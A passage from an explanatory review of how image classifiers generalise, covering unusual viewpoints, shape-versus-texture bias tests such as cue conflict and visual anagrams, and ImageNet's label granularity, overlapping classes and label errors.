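The researchers had included 45 of the 96 rotated pictures because another network failed on them, which biased the test somewhat against networks. On the other 51, the five classifiers averaged 80.0%, still far below people with unlimited time.

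People needed time to recognise the rotated objects, and with only a 40-millisecond glimpse they did about as well as the classifiers. But people and classifiers made different mistakes. Every classifier mistook a rotated stretcher for a matchstick, probably because its legs looked like matches, while most people recognised it from its overall structure.

### Changing which views appear in training

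Researchers have varied the views that a network learns from to test whether the training photographs cause these failures. In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) arranged their pictures in a grid, with a row for each category and a column for each viewpoint. One dataset showed six categories of toy vehicles on a turntable from six viewpoints. They kept some cells for testing and trained on different numbers of the others, keeping the total number of training pictures the same.

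Networks trained on more combinations of category and viewpoint did much better on combinations they had never seen, and slightly worse on those they had. For instance, a network could learn what a bus looks like from the side by seeing buses from other angles and other vehicles from the side. The score combined accuracy on category and viewpoint, and category accuracy alone didn't rise with every increase in the number of combinations.

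Madan and colleagues also looked for changes in the network's units. For each unit, they found the category that activated it most. They then computed its selectivity S and its invariance I from average activations, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

S = (a_preferred − a_others) / (a_preferred + a_others)

I = 1 − (highest − lowest activation for the preferred category across viewpoints)

Suppose a unit's activation averages 0.8 for buses, ranging from 0.7 to 0.9 across viewpoints, and 0.2 for other vehicles. Its selectivity (S) is 0.6 and its invariance (I) is 0.8, which gives a specialisation score, √(S × I), of 0.69. As training covered more combinations of category and viewpoint, the typical score rose along with accuracy on unseen combinations. This is consistent with the idea that the network recognises new views through units like the one in InceptionV1 that responds to a dog's head facing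 either way, though the score and accuracy could have risen together for another reason.

In *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021) found a limit to this kind of transfer. They trained networks to tell 50 individual objects apart, such as 50 models of airplane. The training images showed between 10 and 40 of the airplanes from every direction and the rest only in a narrow band of orientations.

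Networks that had seen more airplanes from every direction were better at recognising the remaining airplanes in new orientations, but only when the new view resembled a familiar one rotated within the image. Seeing more airplanes did not help with views that showed a different side of the airplane. This result held for convolutional networks and a vision transformer. It suggests that a varied collection of chairs won't fully make up for missing views of a particular kind of chair. But telling one airplane from another is harder than telling airplanes from cars, so recognition may transfer to new views better for categories than for individual objects.

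### Newer models and camera settings

Gemini 1.5 Flash's near-human score shows that at least one model could already handle unusual poses in 2024. The models in that comparison are now several generations old, so the low scores of some of them are weak evidence of how current systems perform.

More recent tests mostly measure related skills. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tested whether image models could mark the regions of an object after seeing it from reference viewpoints. Performance typically fell as the new viewpoint moved further from those references, including for DINOv3, one of the strongest models tested. *MultiView-Bench* (2026) tests spatial reasoning in models that handle both images and text. All the models scored below 34% with a single view. With six views, the eight newer models gained 25.5 percentage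 points on average, about twice the gain of the older models that improved. Neither test requires models to identify an object's category, but both suggest that viewpoint still limits what models can work out from a picture.

*Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) describes a method for handling unusual views without retraining. The method searches for a transformed version of the picture that existing models score as more typical, then classifies that version, much as a person might mentally turn an upside-down photograph to recognize what it shows.

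Photographers also tend to use similar camera settings. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025), in *SNAP*, examined the settings stored with pictures in 13 datasets and found that cameras had chosen them automatically for 50% to 80% of the pictures. Most pictures are therefore probably well exposed. To test the effect of camera settings, they photographed everyday objects, such as cups and keyboards, in ordinary poses on a plain cloth. They used 100 simple arrangements, two levels of light and more than 700 combinations of settings.

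Only two of the 23 classifiers, both versions of CLIP, matched their ImageNet accuracy on the whole set of photographs. On the well-exposed photographs alone, eight of the ten best classifiers matched theirs. Every classifier was less accurate on photographs that were too dark or too bright, and the dark ones caused more errors than the bright ones.

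## Shape, texture and colour as evidence for a category

A photograph of a cat contains several kinds of evidence for "cat", called cues, including the animal's outline, fur and colour. In ordinary photographs the cues agree, so a network can reach the right label through any of them, and its accuracy can't be used to tell which ones it used. Since 2018, researchers have disagreed about whether classifiers recognise objects mainly by texture and, if they do, whether the training photographs or the networks' design is responsible.

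### A cat's outline with an elephant's skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs) on pictures that combine the shape of one category with the texture of another. One shows a cat with the skin of an elephant. A ResNet-50 classified the original photograph of the cat as "tabby cat" with 71% probability, but the altered picture as "Indian elephant" with 64% probability.

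The test, called cue conflict, has four steps:

1. Collect 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures, covering 16 everyday categories. An animal's texture is a close-up of its skin or fur, and the texture for "bottle" is a crowd of bottles.
2. Keep only photographs that four standard networks all label correctly.
3. Combine an object with a texture by style transfer. This technique adjusts an image until a network's activations match the layout of one picture and the mixture of patterns in the other, regardless of where those patterns occur.
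4. Show the 1,280 results to people and networks, which assign each picture to one of the 16 categories. Leave out the 80 pictures whose shape and texture come from the same category.

If n_shape is the number of answers that match the shape and n_texture the number that match the texture, then

shape bias = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture)

Ten people had an average shape bias of 95.9%. AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. The researchers told another group of people to ignore shape and pick the texture, but they still had a substantial shape bias.

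The formula leaves out answers that match neither cue. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) repeated the test with their own ResNet-50. Its answer matched the shape for 11.7% of the pictures, the texture for 48.4%, and neither for the remaining 40%. The formula ignores that 40% and gives a shape bias of 11.7/60.1, or 19.5%.

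### Repainting the training photographs

If texture predicts ImageNet's labels well enough, a network can learn to assign them without relying much on shape. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues created Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This mostly preserved the objects' outlines but replaced their surfaces, so texture no longer predicted the label.

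A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted photographs had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% after ordinary training. The researchers used different style-transfer methods for the training and test images, so the network could not have reached 81% just by learning to ignore the traces of one method.

They also trained BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 whose units each cover only a small patch of the picture. A BagNet-9 combines evidence from patches 9 pixels wide, without information about how they are arranged. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the share of pictures whose correct label is among the network's five highest-scoring labels.

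| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet | Trained on Stylized-ImageNet, tested on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% | 82.6% |
| BagNet-33 | 86.4% | 48.9% | 53.0% |
| BagNet-9 | 70.0% | 10.0% | 10.9% |

A network that sees only tiny patches can classify most ImageNet photographs correctly by this lenient standard, but not most of the repainted ones. A network can therefore succeed on the ordinary training photographs without learning how an object's parts fit together.

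Training only on repainted photographs lowered top-1 accuracy on ordinary ones from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both kinds and then fine-tuning on ordinary photographs raised it slightly above the original 76.1%, to 76.7%. Training on both also made the network more accurate on pictures with most kinds of noise, weather effects and digital damage. Geirhos and colleagues attribute this to the network's greater use of shape, but varied training pictures could make a network more robust for other reasons.

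### Crops, blur and noise

Hermann and colleagues tested whether convolutional networks learn shape less easily than texture. They used figures in which many small copies of one letter form a large letter, such as an H made of small S's. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet needed less data to learn the large letter. These networks can therefore learn shape when the labels require it, though the experiment doesn't show which cue they would rely on if both predicted the label.

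The researchers suspected that the random crops used in standard training partly caused the texture bias. A crop often cuts off part of a dog's outline but leaves plenty of fur, so the outline becomes a less reliable predictor. When the researchers replaced random crops with central ones, a ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, although its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%. Shape bias also rose in the other three networks they tested.

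Colour distortion, blur and noise in some of the training photographs each raised shape bias as well. The table shows the effect of combining these changes in a ResNet-50. Each row adds to the changes in the row above, and the last column gives accuracy on hand-drawn sketches of the ImageNet classes.

| Training | Chose the shape | Chose the texture | Shape bias | ImageNet | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
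| Standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| With colour distortion, blur and noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| With crops of at least 64% of the picture | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| With more frequent distortion and longer training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

By the end, the network chose the correct shape more than three times as often, so its higher shape bias doesn't come only from ignoring texture. But nearly all the improvement in accuracy on sketches came from the first set of changes, while shape bias kept rising afterwards, from 36% to 62%. This suggests that a higher shape bias on the cue-conflict test doesn't always mean better recognition of shapes elsewhere.

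### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, rejected the cue-conflict test's main conclusion. They raised three objections to its design:

- The transferred textures also carry colour and pieces of shape, such as the outlines of whole clocks in a clock texture.
- The texture covers the background as well as the object, so it takes up more of the picture than the shape does.
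- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have steered them towards shape.

The second objection has good support. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2025) tested 86 models on cue-conflict pictures with the texture removed from the background. Shape-bias scores rose substantially, about as much as they had risen on the original pictures after training on repainted photographs. Geirhos and colleagues had also found a weaker texture bias when they filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white.

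Burgert and colleagues replaced the conflict with a test that weakens one cue and measures how much accuracy survives. They used 50 photographs from each of 16 categories and altered them in four ways:

- To disrupt global shape, they cut the picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6-by-6 grid, whose pieces are about 37 pixels wide.
- To reduce texture, they applied a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges.
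- To remove colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.

Twenty people took the same test, choosing from written category names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

| Viewer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
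| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept only 28% of its accuracy when small pieces of each photograph were shuffled, which leaves nearly all the texture in place. Texture alone was evidently not enough to classify most of these photographs. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relies mainly on local shape, meaning contours and parts of objects.

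The comparison between 28% and 80% is less reliable because the alterations differ in strength. By the researchers' measures, the filter left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling left only 18% of the shape. A stronger filter might have lowered accuracy much further. Shuffling also creates artificial lines between the pieces. When the researchers drew the lines from an 8-by-8 shuffle onto unshuffled photographs, the standard ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy, compared with 7% after a real 8-by-8 shuffle. So the lines alone lower accuracy considerably, but they don't explain the whole loss.

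A network can follow texture whenever texture and shape conflict and still classify well without it. Suppose an object's texture adds 3 to the logit of its class and its shape adds 2, while no other class scores above 1. In a cue-conflict picture, the texture's class always wins by 3 to 2, which gives a shape bias of zero. In an ordinary photograph, the correct class scores 5, and it still wins with 2 if the texture is removed. The cue-conflict and suppression results therefore contradict each other less than the papers' titles suggest, because a network can prefer one cue in a conflict without depending on it when the cues agree.

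### Everyday, medical and satellite images

The importance of each cue also varies between categories. Burgert and colleagues repeated the suppression test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and found that 88% depended more on local shape than on texture. The exceptions included classes with an obvious repeating pattern. "Zebra", "corn", "spider's web" and "stone wall" depended unusually little on local shape. "Chesapeake Bay retriever" depended unusually heavily on texture.

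Across these 1,000 classes, the network kept an average of 62% of its accuracy with reduced texture, compared with 80% on the 16 broad categories. Part of the difference may come from the choice of photographs, since a ResNet-50 had classified most of those for the broad categories with high confidence. Fine distinctions probably also require more texture. For example, a network can recognise a dog from its outline but may need the coat to tell two breeds apart.

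The researchers trained ResNet-50s on five datasets each of everyday, medical, and satellite or aerial images. Disrupting shape lowered accuracy by far the most on everyday photographs. On satellite images, disrupting shape mattered less and reducing texture mattered much more, perhaps because fields and residential areas look like repeating patterns from above. Removing colour also lowered accuracy noticeably on satellite images.

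Colour mattered most in medical images. Removing it sharply reduced accuracy on most of the medical datasets, which include photographs of skin and microscope images of tissue and blood cells. The exception was a set of chest X-rays, which were already greyscale.

Classifiers of everyday photographs lose little accuracy when colour is removed. When Burgert and colleagues suppressed shape and texture in such photographs, leaving mainly colour, accuracy fell almost to chance. Networks can learn colour easily, and in Hermann and Lampinen's artificial pictures they learned it more readily than shape or texture. The classifiers therefore probably rely little on colour because it predicts the labels poorly, since cars, cups and chairs come in many colours.

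Earlier training data can also affect which features a classifier relies on. Satellite image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet relied somewhat more on shape than those trained only on satellite images, and lost up to 20% less accuracy when texture or colour was removed.

### Squares, circles and the case for architecture

In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Kayyam (2026) argues that texture bias comes from the design of convolutional networks and that more data won't remove it. In Kayyam's view, small filters and pooling favour local patterns over the arrangement of a whole object. Kayyam also objects that tests that suppress a cue never remove it completely, so a network could still use the remaining texture to answer correctly.

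Kayyam's experiment uses pictures of 28 by 28 pixels. In training, every square contains stripes and every circle contains dots, so either shape or texture is enough to classify all the pictures. The objects vary in size and position, and the training set has 5,000 pictures. Kayyam trained a convolutional network, a vision transformer, a multilayer perceptron (a simple network with no built-in knowledge of which pixels are neighbours) and a convolutional network that allows only some of its units to be active. Each was then tested on four kinds of picture:

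- the original pairings
- swapped pairings, such as a square with dots
- texture without an object's outline
- an outline without texture

All the networks classified the original pairings almost perfectly. When the pairings were swapped, their predictions followed the texture, and they were more accurate with texture alone than with shape alone. Restricting how many units could be active made the convolutional network use shape more, but it did not have this effect on textured versions of two standard sets of small pictures, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing.

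This is good evidence that a network can rely on texture over shape even when shape is a perfect predictor. It is much weaker evidence that convolution is the cause, because the multilayer perceptron, which has no convolution, also did better with texture alone than with shape alone. Texture may be easier to detect in these pictures, since stripes fill the whole object while a small square and a small circle differ mostly near the corners.

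Hermann and Lampinen got a different result with other artificial pictures. When they made shape and texture equally predictive, shape was easier to read from the trained networks' activations. They measured what the networks had retained, not which cue decided the label, so both findings could be correct. But together they suggest that a preference found with one set of simple pictures may not hold for another, let alone for photographs.

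Kayyam accepts that augmentation changes how networks behave but argues that the underlying mechanism stays the same and that the texture bias returns on unfamiliar kinds of pictures. The experiment with squares and circles can't test this because it used no augmentation. The paper's abstract, published as *Position*, argues more persuasively that evidence of shape bias often reflects sensitivity to local fragments of contour rather than to an object's overall structure. None of the tests described so far separates these two kinds of sensitivity well.

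### What the ratio hides

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object to how researchers compute shape bias. A network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures has a shape bias of 80%, the same as one that recognises 80% of the shapes and 20% of the textures. A network's score can also rise because it has become worse at recognising textures.

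They also object to limiting the answers to 16 categories. If a network's first choice for a picture of a cat is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", removing "rabbit" from the list turns a wrong answer into a correct one. With all 1,000 labels, ImageNet-trained networks recognised only 4% of the shapes and 21% of the textures in the cue-conflict pictures. With only the 16 categories, the figures were 20% and 30%.

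Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, measures the two cues on separate pictures. It has 6,000 images in 20 groups of classes. Ten groups, such as clocks and hourglasses, have a distinctive shape, and the other ten, such as strawberries and brain coral, have a distinctive texture. For N pictures of one kind, the score depends on the rank r_i of the correct label among all the network's labels for picture i:

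sensitivity = (1/N) Σ_i 1/r_i

If the correct label ranks first, second and fourth on three pictures, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3, or 0.58. A network gets separate sensitivity scores for shape and texture, so it can do well or badly on both.

Scoring shape and texture separately changes the assessment of several training methods. Adversarial training seemed to increase shape bias the most in cue-conflict tests, but in REFINED-BIAS it did not increase sensitivity to either cue. This fits the poor results of adversarially robust ResNets in tests of backgrounds and spurious features. Training on blended or partly masked pictures increased sensitivity to both shape and texture.

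Another example is quantisation, which stores a network's numbers less precisely to save memory. When Kim and colleagues reduced the precision of several ResNets, the networks' accuracy fell and their cue-conflict shape bias rose. REFINED-BIAS showed that the networks were becoming less sensitive to both shape and texture, so the higher shape-bias ratio resulted from damage to the networks.

The new pictures are also clearer to people. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, people's answers agreed with a score of 0.80 for the new textures and 0.29 for the old ones. For shapes, the scores were 0.98 and 0.73.

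On REFINED-BIAS, a standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, almost exactly balanced, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict pictures. But the 0.49 figure compares the shapes of some classes with the textures of others, so it depends on which classes the researchers picked. It also doesn't measure which cue the network follows when both are present. Kim and colleagues validated the benchmark partly by checking that training methods had the effects they expected, which is weak support where those expectations are disputed.

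### The same patches arranged into two animals

Doshi and colleagues designed a test that a classifier can't pass using texture alone. They used a diffusion model to generate 16 square patches that form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another, so only the arrangement distinguishes the two pictures. The set has 72 such pairs, drawn from nine kinds of animal.

A model gets credit for a pair only if it labels both pictures correctly. The share of pairs it gets right is its configural shape score:

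CSS = (pairs with both pictures labelled correctly) / (all pairs)

Random guessing would give 1/81, or about 1.2%.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Configural shape score |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | 61.3% | 5.5% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16), trained with labels | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| SigLIP (ViT-B/16), trained on images with text | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| DINOv2 (ViT-B/14), trained without labels | 84.1% | 61.1% |

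The labelled transformer got 17 of the 72 pairs right and SigLIP got 56, although their ImageNet accuracy is nearly the same. A standard ResNet-50 got only 12. The BagNet's low score suggests that a network can't solve the test by looking for clues where two patches meet.

The comparison between the labelled transformer and SigLIP isn't perfectly controlled. The labelled transformer used its ordinary ImageNet classifier, while SigLIP matched each picture with written category names. They also learned from different data, and the test pictures, which show painted animals on grey backgrounds, may be more like the captioned web pictures SigLIP was trained on. But DINOv2 and the large model EVA-CLIP used classifiers trained on ImageNet and still scored 61.1% and 77.8%, so how the models chose labels doesn't explain the whole gap.

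Training on repainted photographs and adversarial training both greatly increased shape bias but had little or no effect on the configural score. Networks can therefore stop relying on texture without learning how the parts of an object fit together. This supports Kayyam's distinction between local contours and overall structure.

To find out how DINOv2 solved the test, Doshi and colleagues restricted which patches could exchange information in a single layer. The score dropped sharply when each patch could use only patches at most two steps away, especially when the restriction was in a middle layer. Blocking only the nearby patches made little difference. The transformer trained with labels depended less on connections between distant patches.

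Across models, the configural score also correlated more strongly than shape bias (0.76 compared with 0.32) with how much models relied on objects rather than backgrounds in the ImageNet-9 test. The high-scoring models differ from the others in many ways, so something other than better use of arrangement may explain why they depend less on backgrounds.

### Data, training method and architecture

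Training data has the clearest effect on whether a network relies on shape or texture. The same ResNet-50 design depended mostly on local shape in everyday photographs but much more on texture in satellite images. Its shape bias rose from 22% to 81% when the training images were repainted so that texture no longer helped identify the category. Geirhos and colleagues found a similar texture bias in a ResNet-101 trained on OpenImages, so the cause isn't peculiar to ImageNet. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports a shape bias close to the human level in networks whose training input was changed to resemble a growing child's visual experience.

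The training method is hard to separate from the data, because augmentation changes the pictures a network learns from. Burgert and colleagues tested two ResNet-50s with the same design. When local shape was disrupted, the one with modern training kept 62% of its accuracy, while the other kept 28%. The training objective seems to matter less than augmentation. Hermann and colleagues found a shape bias of 37.0% with SimCLR, which learns without labels, and 21.9% with ordinary training on labels. Training on labels with SimCLR's augmentation gave 40.4%, so the augmentation probably explains most of the difference.

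Newer methods use other sources of information during training. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a marked shift towards shape in networks trained with guidance from language. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports a similar shift in networks trained on data that emphasises edges. It appropriately describes this cue-conflict result as a change in preference, not as proof that the networks rely less on texture.

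Architecture has little effect on some measures and a large effect on others. Hermann and colleagues found a shape bias of 23.2% in a ResNet-50 and 20.2% in a version that used attention instead of convolution, so convolution was not the main cause of the texture bias there. In the suppression test, a vision transformer and a ResNet-50 with modern training had very similar results. But a BagNet can't represent the arrangement of distant parts, whatever its training data. The way a transformer encodes position also seems to matter. Transformers trained with labels that encode the positions of patches relative to one another scored 39% to 53% on the anagrams, compared with 23.6% for the standard version. This gap is probably the best evidence for an effect of architecture, though other differences between the models could contribute to it.

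A network may also contain evidence that its final decision hardly uses. Hermann and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the last convolutional layer of a texture-biased ResNet-50, and it identified the shape in 66% of cue-conflict pictures and the texture in 81%. Models that answer questions about pictures can rely more on shape or on texture depending partly on how the question is worded. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2025), Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues found shape biases of 53% to 74% in models that are now several generations old. Changing only the wording moved the shape bias to as low as 49% or as high as 72%, with little effect on accuracy.

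## How the choice of labels and photographs sets a category's limits

A network needs different evidence to tell one dog breed from another than to tell a dog from a car. The features that matter for a class therefore depend on the other classes on the list.

### How the other classes shape a class

The softmax function depends only on the differences between logits, so a feature with the same weight in every class shifts all the logits equally and changes no probabilities. Basic training steps don't build up such shared weight. The correct values t_k and the probabilities p_k each sum to 1 over all the classes, so the factors (t_k − p_k) in the final layer's update rule sum to zero. Each step therefore raises a feature's weight in some classes by exactly as much in total as it lowers it in others.

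ImageNet has separate classes for Norwich and Norfolk terriers, which look very similar except that the Norwich has upright ears and the Norfolk has folded ones. The frequencies in this table are invented.

| Visible feature | Norwich terriers | Norfolk terriers | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's muzzle | 95% | 95% | 5% |
| Upright ears | 90% | 10% | 95% |

Between the two breeds, a muzzle adds ln(0.95/0.95) = 0 to the log-odds, while upright ears add ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 in favour of the Norwich. If someone merges the breeds, in equal numbers, into one "terrier" class whose only rival is "cat", a muzzle adds ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 in favour of "terrier". Upright ears, which half the terriers have, add ln(0.50/0.95) = −0.64. With the same terrier photographs, upright ears have changed from strong evidence for "Norwich" to weak evidence against "terrier".

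*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) points out that ImageNet's labels include 24 breeds of terrier. Training on these labels strongly encourages a network to learn details of ears and coats.

A missing class has the opposite effect. ImageNet has a "canoe" class but none for kayaks. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) report in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* that the training photographs for "canoe" include many kayaks and the validation photographs show only kayaks. The training loss doesn't reward a network for telling the two boats apart. OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, assigned 48% of the validation photographs to the class when it was named "canoe" and 100% when the researchers renamed it "kayak".

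### Training on coarse and fine labels

Someone who only needs to tell carnivores from other animals could train a network on the coarse label "carnivore", or train it on fine labels such as "dog" and "cat" and convert its answers to the coarse label afterwards. *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) compared the two approaches and found that fine labels gave higher accuracy on the coarse task in most of the datasets tested. In three of them, including two subsets of ImageNet, a network trained with fine labels on 40% of the photographs did better than one trained with coarse labels on all of them.

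*Your "Flamingo" is My "Bird"* (2020) trained networks to predict a coarse and a fine label together and varied the weight given to each. Giving the fine label more weight improved the coarse predictions, but giving the coarse label more weight made the fine predictions worse. This makes sense because features that distinguish a flamingo from other birds also help to identify it as a bird, while a network can recognise birds in general without learning what distinguishes flamingos.

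Coarse labels can still be better for locating objects. *On Label Granularity and Object Localization* (2022) tested networks that had to locate objects after training only on class labels. Coarser labels improved the localisation score by 4.3 points for aircraft and 4.4 points for birds. A likely reason is that a small part, such as a bird's head, can be enough to identify the species, while a broader class depends more on the whole body. Coarser labels didn't help on ImageNet, which the paper attributes to its inconsistent label hierarchy.

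### Overlapping classes

Some of ImageNet's classes are almost impossible to tell apart. ImageNet takes its class definitions from WordNet, which defines a "sunglass" as a lens that focuses the sun's rays to start a fire. But the photographs in the "sunglass" class show sunglasses, which also have their own class. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues list other near-duplicates, such as "laptop" and "notebook", in *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020). Tsipras and colleagues found that, for the most ambiguous pairs, no network they examined did much better than chance at choosing between the two labels.

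If two classes contained the same kinds of photographs in equal numbers, a network could do no better than to give each class a probability of 0.5. The factor (t_k − p_k) would then stay at 0.5 for the correct class instead of shrinking towards zero. Training would continue to reward the network for using any accidental difference between the two sets, such as a background that is more common in one set.

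Other classes mix several meanings. WordNet defines "tiger cat" as a striped domestic cat, but people also use the name for small wild cats of Central and South America. The ImageNet class includes photographs of these wild cats and of tigers. When Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP on the class's training photographs, it labelled 57.2% of them "tabby", 23.8% "tiger" and 6.9% "tiger cat". The tiger figure is probably about right, because OpenCLIP also recognised 99.2% of the photographs in the "tiger" class. ImageNet therefore trains a network to call some tigers "tiger cat".

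### Photographs with several objects

A photograph of a desk might show a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse, all of which are ImageNet classes, but it has only one label. That label depends largely on the search that found the picture.

Tsipras and colleagues took possible labels for 10,000 ImageNet validation photographs from the predictions of ten networks. They then asked Mechanical Turk workers about each label separately, as ImageNet's makers had done. For nearly 40% of the photographs, workers accepted another label at least as often as the official one. When other workers saw the most plausible labels side by side and chose one for each object, they selected far fewer labels.

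More than a fifth of the photographs contained objects from several classes. In 650 of these 2,156 photographs, most workers chose a main object other than the one in the official label. Networks still predicted the official label much more often than if they had picked one of the objects at random. For example, they labelled pictures "pickelhaube", a spiked helmet, although people considered the military uniform the main object.

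Beyer and colleagues found a similar pattern. More than three quarters of the photographs with a desktop computer also showed a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Choosing at random among the valid labels would match the official label "desktop computer" about 30% of the time, but two of the best networks matched it 71% of the time. They conclude that networks exploit biases in the labelling. Some of this could be harmless, because a photographer who wants to show a computer may frame it differently from one who wants to show a desk. But the networks had evidently learned which of the objects in a picture is usually chosen as its label, as well as what the objects look like.

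### How many labels are wrong

Later audits found far more wrong labels than ImageNet's makers had, partly because the audits' reviewers compared each label with alternatives. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) first estimated that 6% of the validation labels were wrong, using pictures that an algorithm had flagged as suspicious. When experts also reviewed pictures the algorithm had not flagged, the estimate rose to about 20%.

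The most thorough audit so far is by Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. Seven trained annotators worked through all 50,000 validation photographs and drew boxes around the objects that a person would notice immediately. They found that 3.8% of the photographs contain no object from any ImageNet class. The table compares the audits, using the figures of Volkov and colleagues for photographs with several labels. The error rate for Beyer and colleagues' labels is a calculation by Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*

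| Audit | Photographs with several labels | Wrong original labels |
|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues | 21.6% | – |
| Beyer and colleagues | 14.9% | 15.7% |
| *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* | 11.0% | 6%, later about 20% |
| Volkov and colleagues | 33.3% | about 12% |

Much of the variation comes from the audits' different rules. The 20% estimate counts some pictures with several valid labels as errors, and the 2026 annotators at first tried to mark every visible object, however small. The audits also disagree about individual photographs. For 86% of the photographs, the two relabellings that Guo compared agree on whether the original label is right.

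Labelling errors are concentrated in classes that non-experts find hard to tell apart. An expert who helped Kisel and colleagues accepted 68% of the validation labels for "mink", 44% for "weasel" and 32% for "polecat". Of the 50 photographs labelled "black-footed ferret", only one showed that species and 40 showed domestic ferrets.

These audits cover validation photographs, but a network learns from the training set. If the training labels contain similar systematic errors, networks should reproduce some of them, and some evidence suggests they do. With the 2026 labels, the accuracy of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while that of EVA-02, a strong classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, stayed at about 91%. On single-label photographs where the old and new labels agreed, EVA-02 was far more accurate than GPT-5.4 (96.9% against 80.9%), but where they disagreed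 it was less accurate (35.6% against 46.1%). However, the annotators saw predictions from models like GPT-5.4 in a later round of checking, which may have moved the new labels towards those models' answers.

Many of the pictures that networks appear to get wrong are also wrongly labelled. Guo examined 1,892 validation photographs that 66 classifiers all got wrong and found that 61% of the labels were wrong, compared with 11.1% in the whole set. Only 11% of the 1,892 were correctly labelled pictures of a single object that none of the networks recognised. ImageNet-Hard, which collects pictures that a model got wrong in every crop, has the same problem. Among its pictures taken from ImageNet, 32% have no correct label, about twice the error rate its makers had estimated for the whole set.

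### How voting favours typical pictures

Even when every label is correct, the way pictures are selected affects which examples of a class a network is trained on. Mechanical Turk workers agree most readily on clear, typical pictures, so keeping only pictures with many votes removes unusual ones.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) measured this effect in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* when they repeated ImageNet's original procedure to build new test sets. They collected new photographs from Flickr and calculated each one's selection frequency, the share of workers who said it showed the class. They then built three test sets of 10,000 photographs and removed the wrong labels they noticed.

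| Test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most often selected | 0.93 | +2.1 points |
| Selected by at least 70% of workers | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Matched to the original test set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |

All three sets came from the same pool of photographs, but average accuracy differed by about 14 points between the first and the last. The networks had learned the typical members of each class much better than those that fewer people recognised.

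The drop in accuracy on the matched set was hard to explain because its photographs were supposed to be as easy for people as the originals. Recht and colleagues suspected small differences in how workers had judged the pictures. They doubted that researchers had tuned their networks too closely to the old test set, because networks that did better on the old set also did better on the new one, and their accuracy fell slightly less.

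Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues traced most of the drop to noise in the votes (*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, 2020). With about ten votes per picture, some mediocre photographs get a high score by luck. The new Flickr pictures had not been through a selection process, so they included more such photographs than the original test set. Matching the two sets by score therefore paired some of these new pictures with old ones that were clearer.

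They illustrate the size of the effect with a simple model. If n workers vote on each picture, and α and β describe how selection frequencies vary in the unfiltered pool, the share of the matched set that has the intended mix of pictures is

n / (n + α + β)

With n = 10 and α = β = 2, 10/14 (71%) of the matched set resembles the original set, and the rest resembles the unfiltered pool. In this example, the average true selection frequency is 0.60 in the original set and 0.50 in the pool, so it is 0.57 in the matched set.

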